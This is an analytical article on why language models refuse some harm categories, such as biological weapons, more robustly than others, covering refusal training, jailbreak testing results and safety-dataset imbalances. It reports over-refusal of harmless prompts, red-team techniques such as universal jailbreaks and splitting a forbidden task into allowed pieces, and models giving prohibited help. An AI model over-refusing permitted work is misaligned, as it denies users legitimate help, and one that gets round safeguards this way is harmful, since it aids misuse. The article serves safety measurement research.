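# Why AI models refuse some kinds of harmful request more reliably than others, and how far training allocation explains it

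## Refusal training, harm categories and the causal claim

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from an enormous body of text to continue whatever a user writes. This stage does not teach them to refuse requests for help with a scam or a weapon. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues note in *XSTest* (2023) that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 responded helpfully even to unsafe requests. OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse, and such refusal training has become a standard step in turning a raw model into a product.

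The resulting refusals are uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. One explanation is that developers train models more thoroughly against some harms than against others. Testing this causal claim requires some knowledge of how refusals come about and how researchers count them.

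### How a model comes to refuse

The simplest tool is supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. In safety training, some of the prompts are harmful requests, and the good answers to them are refusals.

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one, and preference optimisation exploits this. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and a human labeller picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$ such that

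$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean a labeller is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a three-point lead means a probability of about 95 per cent that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. If labellers reliably prefer the refusal when someone asks for a bomb recipe, refusing becomes the high-scoring answer to that request.

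Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains the model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

Newer systems use a written policy and an automatic grader for much of the work that labellers did. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used in GPT-5. Every safety prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has its own specification of safe and unsafe output. In the supervised stage, the developers put the specification before the prompt, have a reasoning model consult it and answer, and discard any answer that a judge model finds unsafe. They then train on the prompt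 and answer without the specification, so that the model learns to follow the rules without being shown them.

In the reinforcement stage, graders give each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is $h \cdot s$. A perfectly helpful answer that clearly breaks the policy gets 1 × 0 = 0. In an invented example, a curt refusal might get 0.2 × 1 and an answer that gives only harmless generalities and suggests a proper source might get 0.7 × 1, so training favours the second. OpenAI's earlier models learned only to comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues sent o3, one of those models, two differently worded requests for the same firing-circuit figures for a pyrotechnic charge. It refused the more suspicious-sounding request and answered the other in full.

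Refusal training uses harm categories from the start. A developer can give one category many prompts and a carefully tuned grader, and another only a few prompts and a rough grader.

An external classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and can block them, adds protection without any training of the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which Anthropic relaxes for vetted Mythos users. When the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 detect a request in these fields, an older model answers instead, according to a company statement in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Such screens can hinder legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* relays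 a report from the testing company Vals AI of nearly 100 per cent refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that some screens cover only one harm category. Anyone who attacks a finished product therefore tests the model and its screens together, and can easily mistake a classifier's effect for the effect of training. The jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) avoid this problem because OpenAI ran those tests on the model without its production classifiers. Training allocation, the supposed cause of uneven refusals, means how a developer divides safety examples, training weight, testing time and added safeguards among harm categories. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

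### Categories, rates and averages

A harm category is a class of requests that could lead to the same sort of harm, such as biological weapons, fraud or self-harm. Researchers and developers define these categories differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merged the schemes of ten earlier test sets into 44 categories, splitting catch-alls like "illegal activities" into fraud, animal-related crimes and so on, and assembled ten harmful instructions for each. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests and renamed "violence" as "gore". How uneven a model's refusals look depends partly on how the categories are drawn, because a broad category can include a narrower type of request that the model refuses less reliably, which a finer scheme would reveal.

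The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful answer. To measure either, a tester needs a rule for classifying mixed responses. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps, even if it opens with an apology, and as a refusal if it begins "Sure" but gives no useful content.

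Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn against treating an attack success rate as a property of the model alone. The rate also depends on which prompts the testers chose, on the judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack worked), and on how many tries the attacker gets. The number of tries alone can outweigh everything else. If a single try succeeds 5 per cent of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-0.95^K$, which is 40 per cent for ten tries and 92 per cent for fifty. A fair comparison between categories needs equal numbers of tries and equally strict judges, and published scores often don't meet these conditions. In Anthropic's tests with long conversations, each risk area has its own grading rubric, and Anthropic tells readers not to compare the scores across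 categories.

Sound rates can still mislead once somebody averages them. Here is an invented test of 1,000 harmful requests:

| Harm category | Requests | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Cyberattacks | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Self-harm | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Fraud | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The overall failure rate is 3 per cent, but the model fails on fraud requests at ten times that rate. Those failures barely affect the total because the test contains so few fraud requests. Giving each category equal weight raises the average to 8.75 per cent, which makes the problem easier to notice but doesn't match the rate for any of the four categories. Real test sets are also uneven. In the ten that Xie and colleagues examined, self-harm had roughly a third as many requests as fraud. A low overall rate can hide a weak category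 in real models too. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal assistants, Muse Spark 1.2 had a comparatively low overall rate of unsafe responses to spoken requests but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all these measures but be useless. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. The usual test for it is XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that use alarming words, such as questions about where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, such as a prompt about killing a person to match one about killing a Python process, so a model cannot pass by agreeing to everything. Annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial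 refusal, which includes answers that first refuse and then help anyway.

In 2023 Meta's Llama 2, running with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues traced this to oversensitivity to particular words. A model with a low overall refusal rate can still over-refuse on one topic. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 per cent of the safe prompts overall, but 52 per cent of those about the private details of fictional characters. Anthropic, using its own set of sensitive but harmless prompts, now reports over-refusal rates for Fable 5.1 of 0 per cent through its programming interface and 0.34 per cent on the claude.ai website.

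### When an answer counts as a failure

Developers' policies permit some answers that look like failures to refuse. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing allows a broad overview of car thieves' methods, but nothing that would materially help a thief. SORRY-Bench lists legal advice as potentially unsafe, yet most of the models it tested gave such advice, probably because their developers saw no reason to forbid it. A benchmark that counts these answers as successful attacks is measuring a disagreement between its own policy and the developer's.

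The line between allowed and forbidden work can be hard to place, even with the transcripts. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, Anthropic classed one as finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into individually allowed pieces. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but in each case a weaker second model supplied the critical steps.

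In a plain failure, the user openly asks for something the policy forbids and the model provides it. AISI has seen models answer some malicious requests without any trick. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds before a conversation), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of openly harmful single requests, compared with 96.34 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical details. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the responses it counted as harmful discouraged drug use.

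Other refusals hold when a user first asks but fail when the user pushes, whether with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the refusal) or just through a long conversation. Refusal robustness is how reliably a model keeps refusing under such pressure. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded harmlessly to 99.30 per cent of single requests. That score alone would make the problem look nearly solved, but the model behaved appropriately throughout only 60 per cent of simulated conversations. The gap is not a clean estimate of the effect of pressure, because the two measures differ and the second has a margin of 14 points either way.

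Too little refusal training could plausibly cause a model both to fail to refuse and to give refusals that don't hold up. It doesn't explain answers that the developer meant to allow, so any comparison of categories has to exclude those first.

### The claim as an argument

AISI comes close to asserting the causal claim. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources spent developing, testing and deploying them, and it found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$). But here AISI is comparing whole systems. It gives more specific explanations for differences between categories within a system: some monitors cover only one category, and misuse with few benign applications may be easier to defend against.

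*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of models from several developers, points more directly to training data. The models protected some demographic groups more than others, in the same pattern across developers. The paper favours the explanation that safety datasets concentrate on kinds of harmful content that get public attention and neglect others, such as language that targets disabled people, but it notes that model behaviour alone cannot confirm this.

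Spelled out, the claim needs five premises:

1. Refusal robustness differs between harm categories.
2. Training allocation differs between harm categories.
3. Giving a category less makes its refusals weaker.
4. Transfer, a gain in refusal in one category from training on another, does not cancel that effect.
5. Rival causes do not explain the differences away.

Finding that models refuse less reliably in neglected categories would not show that the neglect is the cause. Suppose a developer devotes a lot of training to biological weapons, and that category turns out to be the best defended. The training may be the reason, or the category may have few legitimate requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, which lets the developer refuse broadly without turning away many legitimate users. A correlation can also hide a real benefit. If a developer keeps adding data to a category because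 the model keeps failing there, the category will have both a large allocation and poor results, even if the data helped. The clearest evidence would come from changing the allocation while holding everything else fixed.

Transfer between harm categories also threatens the claim, because if refusing were one general skill, it would hardly matter which category supplied the training examples. In *Safety for Whom?* (a separate paper from the benchmark of the same name), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation. All their harmful training prompts were political, yet the average rate of unsafe responses on three general harm benchmarks fell from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 per cent, so much of what transferred may have been a readiness to refuse anything that sounds dangerous.

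Rival causes probably explain some of the unevenness. The causal claim requires only that a substantial part remain after accounting for them. The size of that remainder is an empirical question, and it may differ from one pair of categories to another.

Training experiments can show how a given set of category weights affects a model, but developers need a separate justification for choosing those weights. A category weight is a number that sets how much a failure in one category counts relative to a failure in another. Choosing it means judging severity (how much harm follows when someone gets an answer and uses it) and frequency (how often such requests come up in real use). Someone can therefore accept all five premises and think it right to protect biology far better than fraud, or reject the causal claim and still object to the priorities.

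## How much refusal robustness differs between categories

The most striking evidence that refusal robustness differs between harm categories comes from AISI's attempts to break leading models. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests and get answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Davies, whose team does this work, says that finding one took roughly five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms on the same model, so general differences between models can't explain the thirty-fold gap. Davies's examples show a smaller difference between companies, whose latest models took from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

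AISI also reports a 40-fold difference within a single category, biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. The testers broke the older model in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but they needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the newer one. AISI saw much less progress outside biology, which suggests that the gap between biology and the other categories is fairly recent.

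Davies attributes the gap within a single model to "dedicated investment from companies" in protecting a subset of misuse requests, through extra training or classifiers around the model. AISI's other explanations, a biology-only monitor or the scarcity of benign uses, could also account for part of the gap. Neither Davies nor AISI says how much the companies spent on each category, so the link between investment and robustness rests on the testers' judgement.

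AISI compared attack results from a public contest with scores on GPQA, a standard capability test, and found that capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness between models. This weak link supports the investment explanation only indirectly, because the contest results average over many kinds of malicious request and so can't explain why a single model resists biology requests better than other harmful requests.

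Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on what the testers already know, and a newly published attack can cut the time from hours to minutes without any change in the model. The testers also improve, which makes results from different dates harder to compare. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, and it warns that a model's compliance doesn't mean the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

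Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose a search has the same small chance of success in every minute. If two categories were equally hard to break, the search in the first would still take at least $r$ times as long as the search in the second with probability $1/(1+r)$. For a thirty-fold difference, that is 1 in 31, or about 3 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because experts don't search at random, but it suggests that one pair of searches is decent evidence of a real difference and poor evidence of its size. If the true ratio were 5, the observed ratio would still be 30 or more about one time in seven. The evidence for the direction of the difference doesn't rest on a single pair, because AISI has often found other harms much easier to attack than biology.

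### Unevenness from chance alone

Benchmarks can divide harms much more finely than "biology" and "other", but often with few requests in each category. SORRY-Bench, for instance, has 44 categories with ten requests in each. Imagine testing a model on this design whose true failure rate is 20 per cent in every category. Its refusals are perfectly even, yet the results would look something like this:

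| Harmful answers out of 10 | Chance for any one category | Expected number of categories out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 11.8 |
| 2 | 30.2% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 3.9 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 1.4 |

About five categories would show no failures, and one or two would show a failure rate of at least 50 per cent. In about three out of four such tests, the gap between the best and worst categories would be at least 50 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. These differences would be due to chance, so they would not be evidence that developers had neglected the worst categories.

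A confidence interval makes the problem visible. If a model gives $k$ harmful answers to $n$ requests and $\hat p = k/n$, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true failure rate has the endpoints

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If a model gives harmful answers to one request in a sample of ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 2 to 40 per cent. If it gives three, the interval runs from 11 to 60 per cent. Two categories with measured rates of 10 and 30 per cent could easily have the same true rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 20 and 30 per cent, a tester needs about 290 requests in each category. Comparing many categories also produces false positives. Forty-four categories make 946 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5 per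 cent level would flag about 47 of them as different even if every category were equally robust.

Running the same ten requests many times, or on many models, is of limited help. If a few of the ten are poorly chosen and easy to get answered, every model will look weak in that category because of a flaw in the test.

### Benchmarks with many harm categories

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise with a large sample. It tests five small or older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, on 10,389 scripted conversations in 26 categories, an average of about 400 per category. Pooled over the five models, a first attempt succeeded at least 79 per cent of the time in categories such as cyber intrusion, phishing, child abuse and high-risk medical or financial advice. For manipulation and the risks of interacting with AI, the rate was as low as 60 per cent. With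 400 conversations, the margin of error on a 60 per cent rate is about 5 points either way, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap.

Disagreement between graders is a bigger worry. On one small DeepSeek model, one automatic grader counted 83 per cent of the attacks as successful and another counted 27 per cent, a difference about three times the size of the gap between categories. The disagreement also varies with the kind of harm. In one comparison on the same model, two graders' verdicts matched 91 per cent of the time for financial theft and 22 per cent for unlicensed legal advice. A grader that is stricter about some harms than others will create apparent differences between categories even if the model treats them all alike.

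Song and colleagues also built the benchmark from conversations that had already worked on several models, which inflates the success rates and could have widened or narrowed the gaps between categories. The ranking also depends on the test format, because a category can look well defended just because the test was short. For the five categories with the lowest single-prompt success rates, six-turn conversations on the same kinds of harm had success rates up to 44.8 points higher.

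If developers train hardest against the most widely condemned harms, it is surprising that child abuse is among the categories where refusals are weakest. But the problems with the graders make it hard to know how much weight to give this result.

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) evaluated far more models, 121 in total, on 46 tests. For each model and test, they subtracted the worst category score from the best, then averaged these differences. The relevant gap for harm categories is in safety alignment, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. That gap averages 16.8 points, and the average standard deviation across categories is 5.6. The gap they emphasise most, 47.0 points for jailbreak robustness, is mainly between styles of attack.

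Part of that 16.8-point gap must be noise. Two of the safety tests have about 550 requests across 14 categories, or roughly 39 per category if the split is even. On such a test, a model with a true failure rate of 5 per cent in every category would still show an average gap of about 11 points by chance.

Some individual differences are too large for that explanation. On the WildGuard test, with about 150 requests per category, Grok 3 mini (listed in the study as Grok 3) scored above 90 in two categories and below 70 in three others. Its successor partly closed those gaps. Most of the other commercial systems in the study were also small or fast versions from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to today's leading models.

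Scores can depend more on the test than on the category. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored at least 98 on seven of the nine safety tests but only 42 and 31 on the other two, which use outside moderation tools as graders. All 20 models with detailed results scored 100 on the easiest test, so it can't be used to compare categories. Deniz and colleagues found much wider variation in over-refusal, with an average gap of 41.1 points, although their tests for it mix topics such as self-harm with types of wording such as figurative language.

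### Separate hazards in the systems of 2026

For recent frontier systems, the most detailed comparison comes from the nonprofit FAR.AI. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026 against 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an expert had designed. They counted an attack as universal in a domain if it worked on at least 75 per cent of that domain's 72 requests. From the random attacks they then estimated what an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find a universal one. The attacker in this calculation tries each candidate on eight requests and pays for a full test only if it looks promising. The estimates, in US dollars, were:

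| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | over 14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | over 14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |

Grok and Gemini are much more robust in biology than in any other domain. The researchers found no universal attack there, and the lower bound on the cost of one is nearly 70 times the cost in Grok's next most expensive domain and 24 times the cost in Gemini's. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show no differences between domains, because the method assigns the same lower bound, 14,200 dollars, wherever the researchers found no universal attack. The table would therefore look the same even if one of these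 systems were ten times as robust in biology as in chemistry.

The automatic grader could have exaggerated biology's lead. People who checked its verdicts found that it had missed 33 per cent of the successful attempts in biology (95 per cent interval: 23 to 46) but only 11 per cent in cyber (5 to 24). This is a serious flaw because, if the grader missed a third of harmful answers at random, even an attack that worked every time would score about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold for counting as universal.

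Two other results make it unlikely that the grader's errors explain the whole difference. The grader also missed 27 per cent of successes in explosives, yet universal attacks were easy to find there. And ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

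Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, raises the possibility that developers could have hardened models against requests in the other domains but didn't. The comparison is imperfect, because outside experts thought some of the chemistry and explosives requests had plausible legitimate uses, which might make a model more likely to answer. But they had fewer such doubts about the radiological, nuclear and cyber requests, and the safeguards in those domains were nearly as easy to break.

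The order of the four weaker domains is much less certain. In the table, cyber is Grok's best-defended domain after biology, at 206 dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, uses a different measure of cost, which puts cyber at 24 dollars and makes it Grok's weakest domain. Gemini's cheapest domain to attack is chemistry if the attacker screens candidates first and explosives if not, though biology is the most expensive in both cases.

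Newer models' safeguards are no stronger for biology than for chemistry. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4 per cent for chemical misuse and 2.9 per cent for biological misuse with GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 and 3.3 per cent with GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 per cent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

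Biology came out slightly worse on all three models, but three results would all lean the same way a quarter of the time by chance. The differences between models are larger than the differences between hazards. An attempt at chemical misuse was about four times as likely to succeed on Gemini 4 Neon as on Astra, and in a Gray Swan contest that month, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per cent across models.

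Google's flagship had a large biology advantage in July, and a newer Google model had none in November. Google may have strengthened its chemical safeguards between the tests. The two tests also measure different things, since safeguards can let through a few per cent of single attempts without being vulnerable to a universal attack. The date of a test can matter too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes biology scores that change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards.

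Robustness can also be similar across categories because refusals almost always fail in all of them. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain they tested, from chemical and biological weapons to cyberattacks and terrorism.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested common AI platforms and found that they helped create viable attack plans (*Artificial Intelligence*, GAO-27-108814, November 2026). The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, 2026). The plans were for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*,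 2026).

These failures are serious, but they are weak evidence about how much refusal robustness differs between categories. Neither scenario involved a harm that other testers had found to be well defended, such as biological weapons. Four platforms are also too few to estimate a failure rate, since even four failures out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51 to 100 per cent. The GAO result does not contradict FAR.AI's failure to find universal attacks on Claude or GPT in explosives, because an investigator needs only one usable plan, while a universal attack has to work on three quarters of the requests.

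After these checks, the best-supported difference is that some systems refuse biology requests more robustly than most other harmful requests. AISI and FAR.AI found this with different methods, and FAR.AI found it in two companies' models. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large, and the grader problem doesn't explain the change between Grok versions. But both organisations tested complete products, including any classifiers the companies had added. There is less evidence about refusal training alone, and it comes largely from small open models, where the differences between categories are modest and hard to separate from differences between graders.

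### Choosing a summary measure

How uneven a model appears also depends on how one condenses the category results into a single number. Four common choices are the average failure rate with equal weight for each category, the rate in the worst category, the gap between worst and best, and a severity-weighted rate. If $f_c$ is the failure rate in category $c$ and $w_c$ is the weight for its severity, the weighted rate is

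$$\frac{\sum_c w_c f_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

In the table below, Model A has the failure rates from the earlier invented test, and Models B and C are new. The severity weights, also invented, are 100 for biological weapons, 10 for cyberattacks, 5 for self-harm and 1 for fraud.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1% | 5% | 98% |
| Cyberattacks | 2% | 5% | 99% |
| Self-harm | 2% | 5% | 100% |
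| Fraud | 30% | 5% | 100% |
| **Average** | 8.75% | 5% | 99.25% |
| **Worst category** | 30% | 5% | 100% |
| **Gap** | 29 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| **Severity-weighted rate** | 1.4% | 5% | 98.2% |

Model B does better than Model A on the average failure rate, the worst category and the gap between categories. Model A does better on the severity-weighted rate because it fails mostly on fraud, which has a lower severity weight. Model C has a gap of only 2 points but is useless as a safeguard because it fails often in every category, much like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in FAR.AI's test. The gap is the most direct measure of unevenness, but it can only be interpreted alongside the overall failure rate.

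Noise distorts the worst-category failure rate and the gap between the best and worst categories more than it distorts the average. In the example with 44 equally robust categories, the average over all 440 requests would usually land within about 4 points of the true 20 per cent. The worst category would show a failure rate of about 50 per cent on average, even though it differs from the others only by chance. Chance also makes the best category look better than it is, which widens the gap further. Adding more small categories makes both the worst-category rate and the gap look worse, even if the model stays the same.

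MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* uses another measure, the resilience gap, which is the share of acceptable answers under ordinary conditions minus the share under attack. MLCommons reports it for each hazard as well as overall. It uses the same graders for both conditions, which removes some of the problems with comparing categories, since a grader that is always strict about one hazard lowers both shares. However, a category can have a small resilience gap and still be unsafe. If attacks lower the share of acceptable answers from 99 to 79 per cent in one category and from 60 to 55 per cent in another, the second has the smaller gap (5 points rather than 20) but is less safe both with and without an attack.

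The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a composite Safety Index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations, which mainly cover harms that nearly everyone condemns, including offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It avoids many disputes over what counts as a failure by leaving out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response. Models also gain points for answering harmless requests of the same type, but refusing harmful ones carries more weight. Customers can use the index to choose between models but, like any average, it can hide a weak category.

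A severity-weighted rate is closest to what most people care about, but it needs a lot of data in the categories where harmful answers are rarest. With the invented weights above, biological weapons account for 86 per cent of the weight. If a tester sends ten biology requests and the model refuses them all, the Wilson interval for the true failure rate still runs from 0 to 28 per cent. To bring the upper end down to 1 per cent, the tester would need about 380 biology requests with no failures.

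## How safety data and effort are divided among categories

Anthropic's extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity show that developers treat harm categories differently. Measuring the difference is harder, because a developer can favour a category in several ways that share no common unit.

| Form of allocation | What the developer decides | What the bare figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | How many harmful prompts and good answers to train on | Many examples may be near-copies |
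| Variety | How many topics, phrasings and attack styles the examples cover | Each kind may have only a few examples |
| Loss or reward weight | How much an error in the category counts during training | A few heavily weighted examples may teach the model little beyond themselves |
| Expert testing | How long specialists spend attacking the model | Testing helps only if somebody fixes what the testers find |
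| Policy detail | How precisely the rules separate allowed from forbidden answers | Graders may apply detailed rules badly |
| External classifiers | Which topics a separate model screens | The main model's own refusals may be weak |

Counts and weights can pull in opposite directions. Imagine a developer with 8,000 training examples for fraud and 1,000 for biological weapons. Training works by reducing the loss, a measure of the model's error. If category $c$ has $n_c$ examples, each with weight $\lambda_c$, and the model's errors start out about equally large in every category, then the category's share of the total loss is

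$$\frac{\lambda_c n_c}{\sum_k \lambda_k n_k}$$

If all examples have equal weight, fraud accounts for 89 per cent of the loss from these two categories. If each biology example has a weight of 8, the two categories contribute equally. Showing the model each biology example eight times has much the same effect.

The same imaginary developer might pay virologists to spend 500 hours attacking the model, write ten pages of rules on laboratory work and put a classifier in front of the model. It might give fraud only an afternoon of testing and one paragraph of policy. Fraud would then have more examples than biology, but biology would get more of nearly everything else.

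Such a split would not be surprising. Almost anyone can write a request for help with a scam, but writing a realistic request about a pathogen takes expertise, and a public collection of useful answers to it would be dangerous. Classifiers can also reduce the pressure to train the model to refuse. If a classifier blocks nearly every biology request, tests of the finished product won't show whether the model itself refuses reliably.

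### Crowded and thin categories in public datasets

Outsiders can count examples only where the data is public. Xie and colleagues counted them in the ten earlier datasets behind SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. They had GPT-4 sort the prompts, then four of the researchers read those that fit no category and added or split categories until the scheme needed no more changes.

The earlier datasets had especially many examples of fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and the promotion of social stereotypes, but few of self-harm, crimes against animals and violations involving personal data. Xie and colleagues think the datasets favoured harms that people perceive as more common.

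After the researchers removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had too few left for a balanced test, so they wrote many new ones. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to one in the earlier datasets.

Many of those ten datasets exist to test models, so their imbalance is only indirect evidence about training. It could affect training if developers fix the failures that popular tests reveal, because they would then do more work on fraud than on self-harm. Developers who build training data from other sources may not have the same imbalance.

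Anthropic's published red-team data is better evidence, because Anthropic used it to train the preference model that scored Claude's answers, and Meta used it in the safety training of Llama 2. It consists of 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive answers out of a model. Only 742 of them have topic labels from the workers, so Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, used software to group the conversations into 38 topics and then matched the topics to broad types of risk. Three types agreed well with the workers' labels:

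| Type of risk | Conversations | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses, such as making drugs | 12,397 | 52% |
| Discrimination and hateful content | 9,907 | 41% |
| Information hazards, such as leaks of private data | 1,713 | 7% |

The largest type has 7.2 times as many conversations as the smallest, but this ratio is imprecise because it depends on how the conversations were sorted. The software couldn't assign 11,365 conversations to any topic. If these were split equally among the five risk types in the original scheme, the ratio would fall to about 3.7. Harandizadeh and colleagues also dropped two types, misinformation and harms from the interaction between people and chatbots, because the software identified them poorly. Finer categories could raise or lower the ratio. Information hazards would remain the smallest of the three types under most reasonable assumptions.

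The conversations were open-ended, so the counts probably show which attacks the workers thought of trying. The ratio may therefore have come about without anyone at Anthropic choosing it.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid accidental imbalances among harm categories. Its dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 44,600 prompts in 19 categories, an average of about 2,350 prompts per category. An earlier dataset, BeaverTails, took all its prompts from the internet, which Ji and colleagues say may have produced a long tail, with a few full categories and many sparse ones. For the new dataset, they generated the prompts for each category separately, mostly with language models that worked from written guidelines and examples.

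To get a spread of severity, they also asked the models for three prompts at a time, ranging from minor to severe harm. Even so, of the roughly 122,000 pairs that annotators judged unsafe, 72.5 per cent were moderate, 14 per cent severe and 13.5 per cent minor. Part of the reason may be that the moderate level is broad, covering most acts that break the law and harm individuals. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, while severe harm is widespread, lasting and serious enough to need a national or international response.

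Ji and colleagues then trained a moderation model on these labels. It caught 85 per cent of the moderate cases, 64 per cent of the severe ones and 47 per cent of the minor ones. It may have caught more of the moderate cases because it had more examples of them, but severe and minor harm had nearly equal shares of the data, so the number of examples can't explain the gap between those two.

Even careful category counts can mislead when categories overlap. In this dataset, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and privacy violations often appear together with cybercrime. One example can therefore count towards two categories, and a category that seems to have few examples may benefit from those in a related category.

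### What a large dataset can lack

A large dataset can also have a gap that counting examples per category would not reveal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counts 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a collection for training safety classifiers. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". The collection has no example of a response that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful content anyway.

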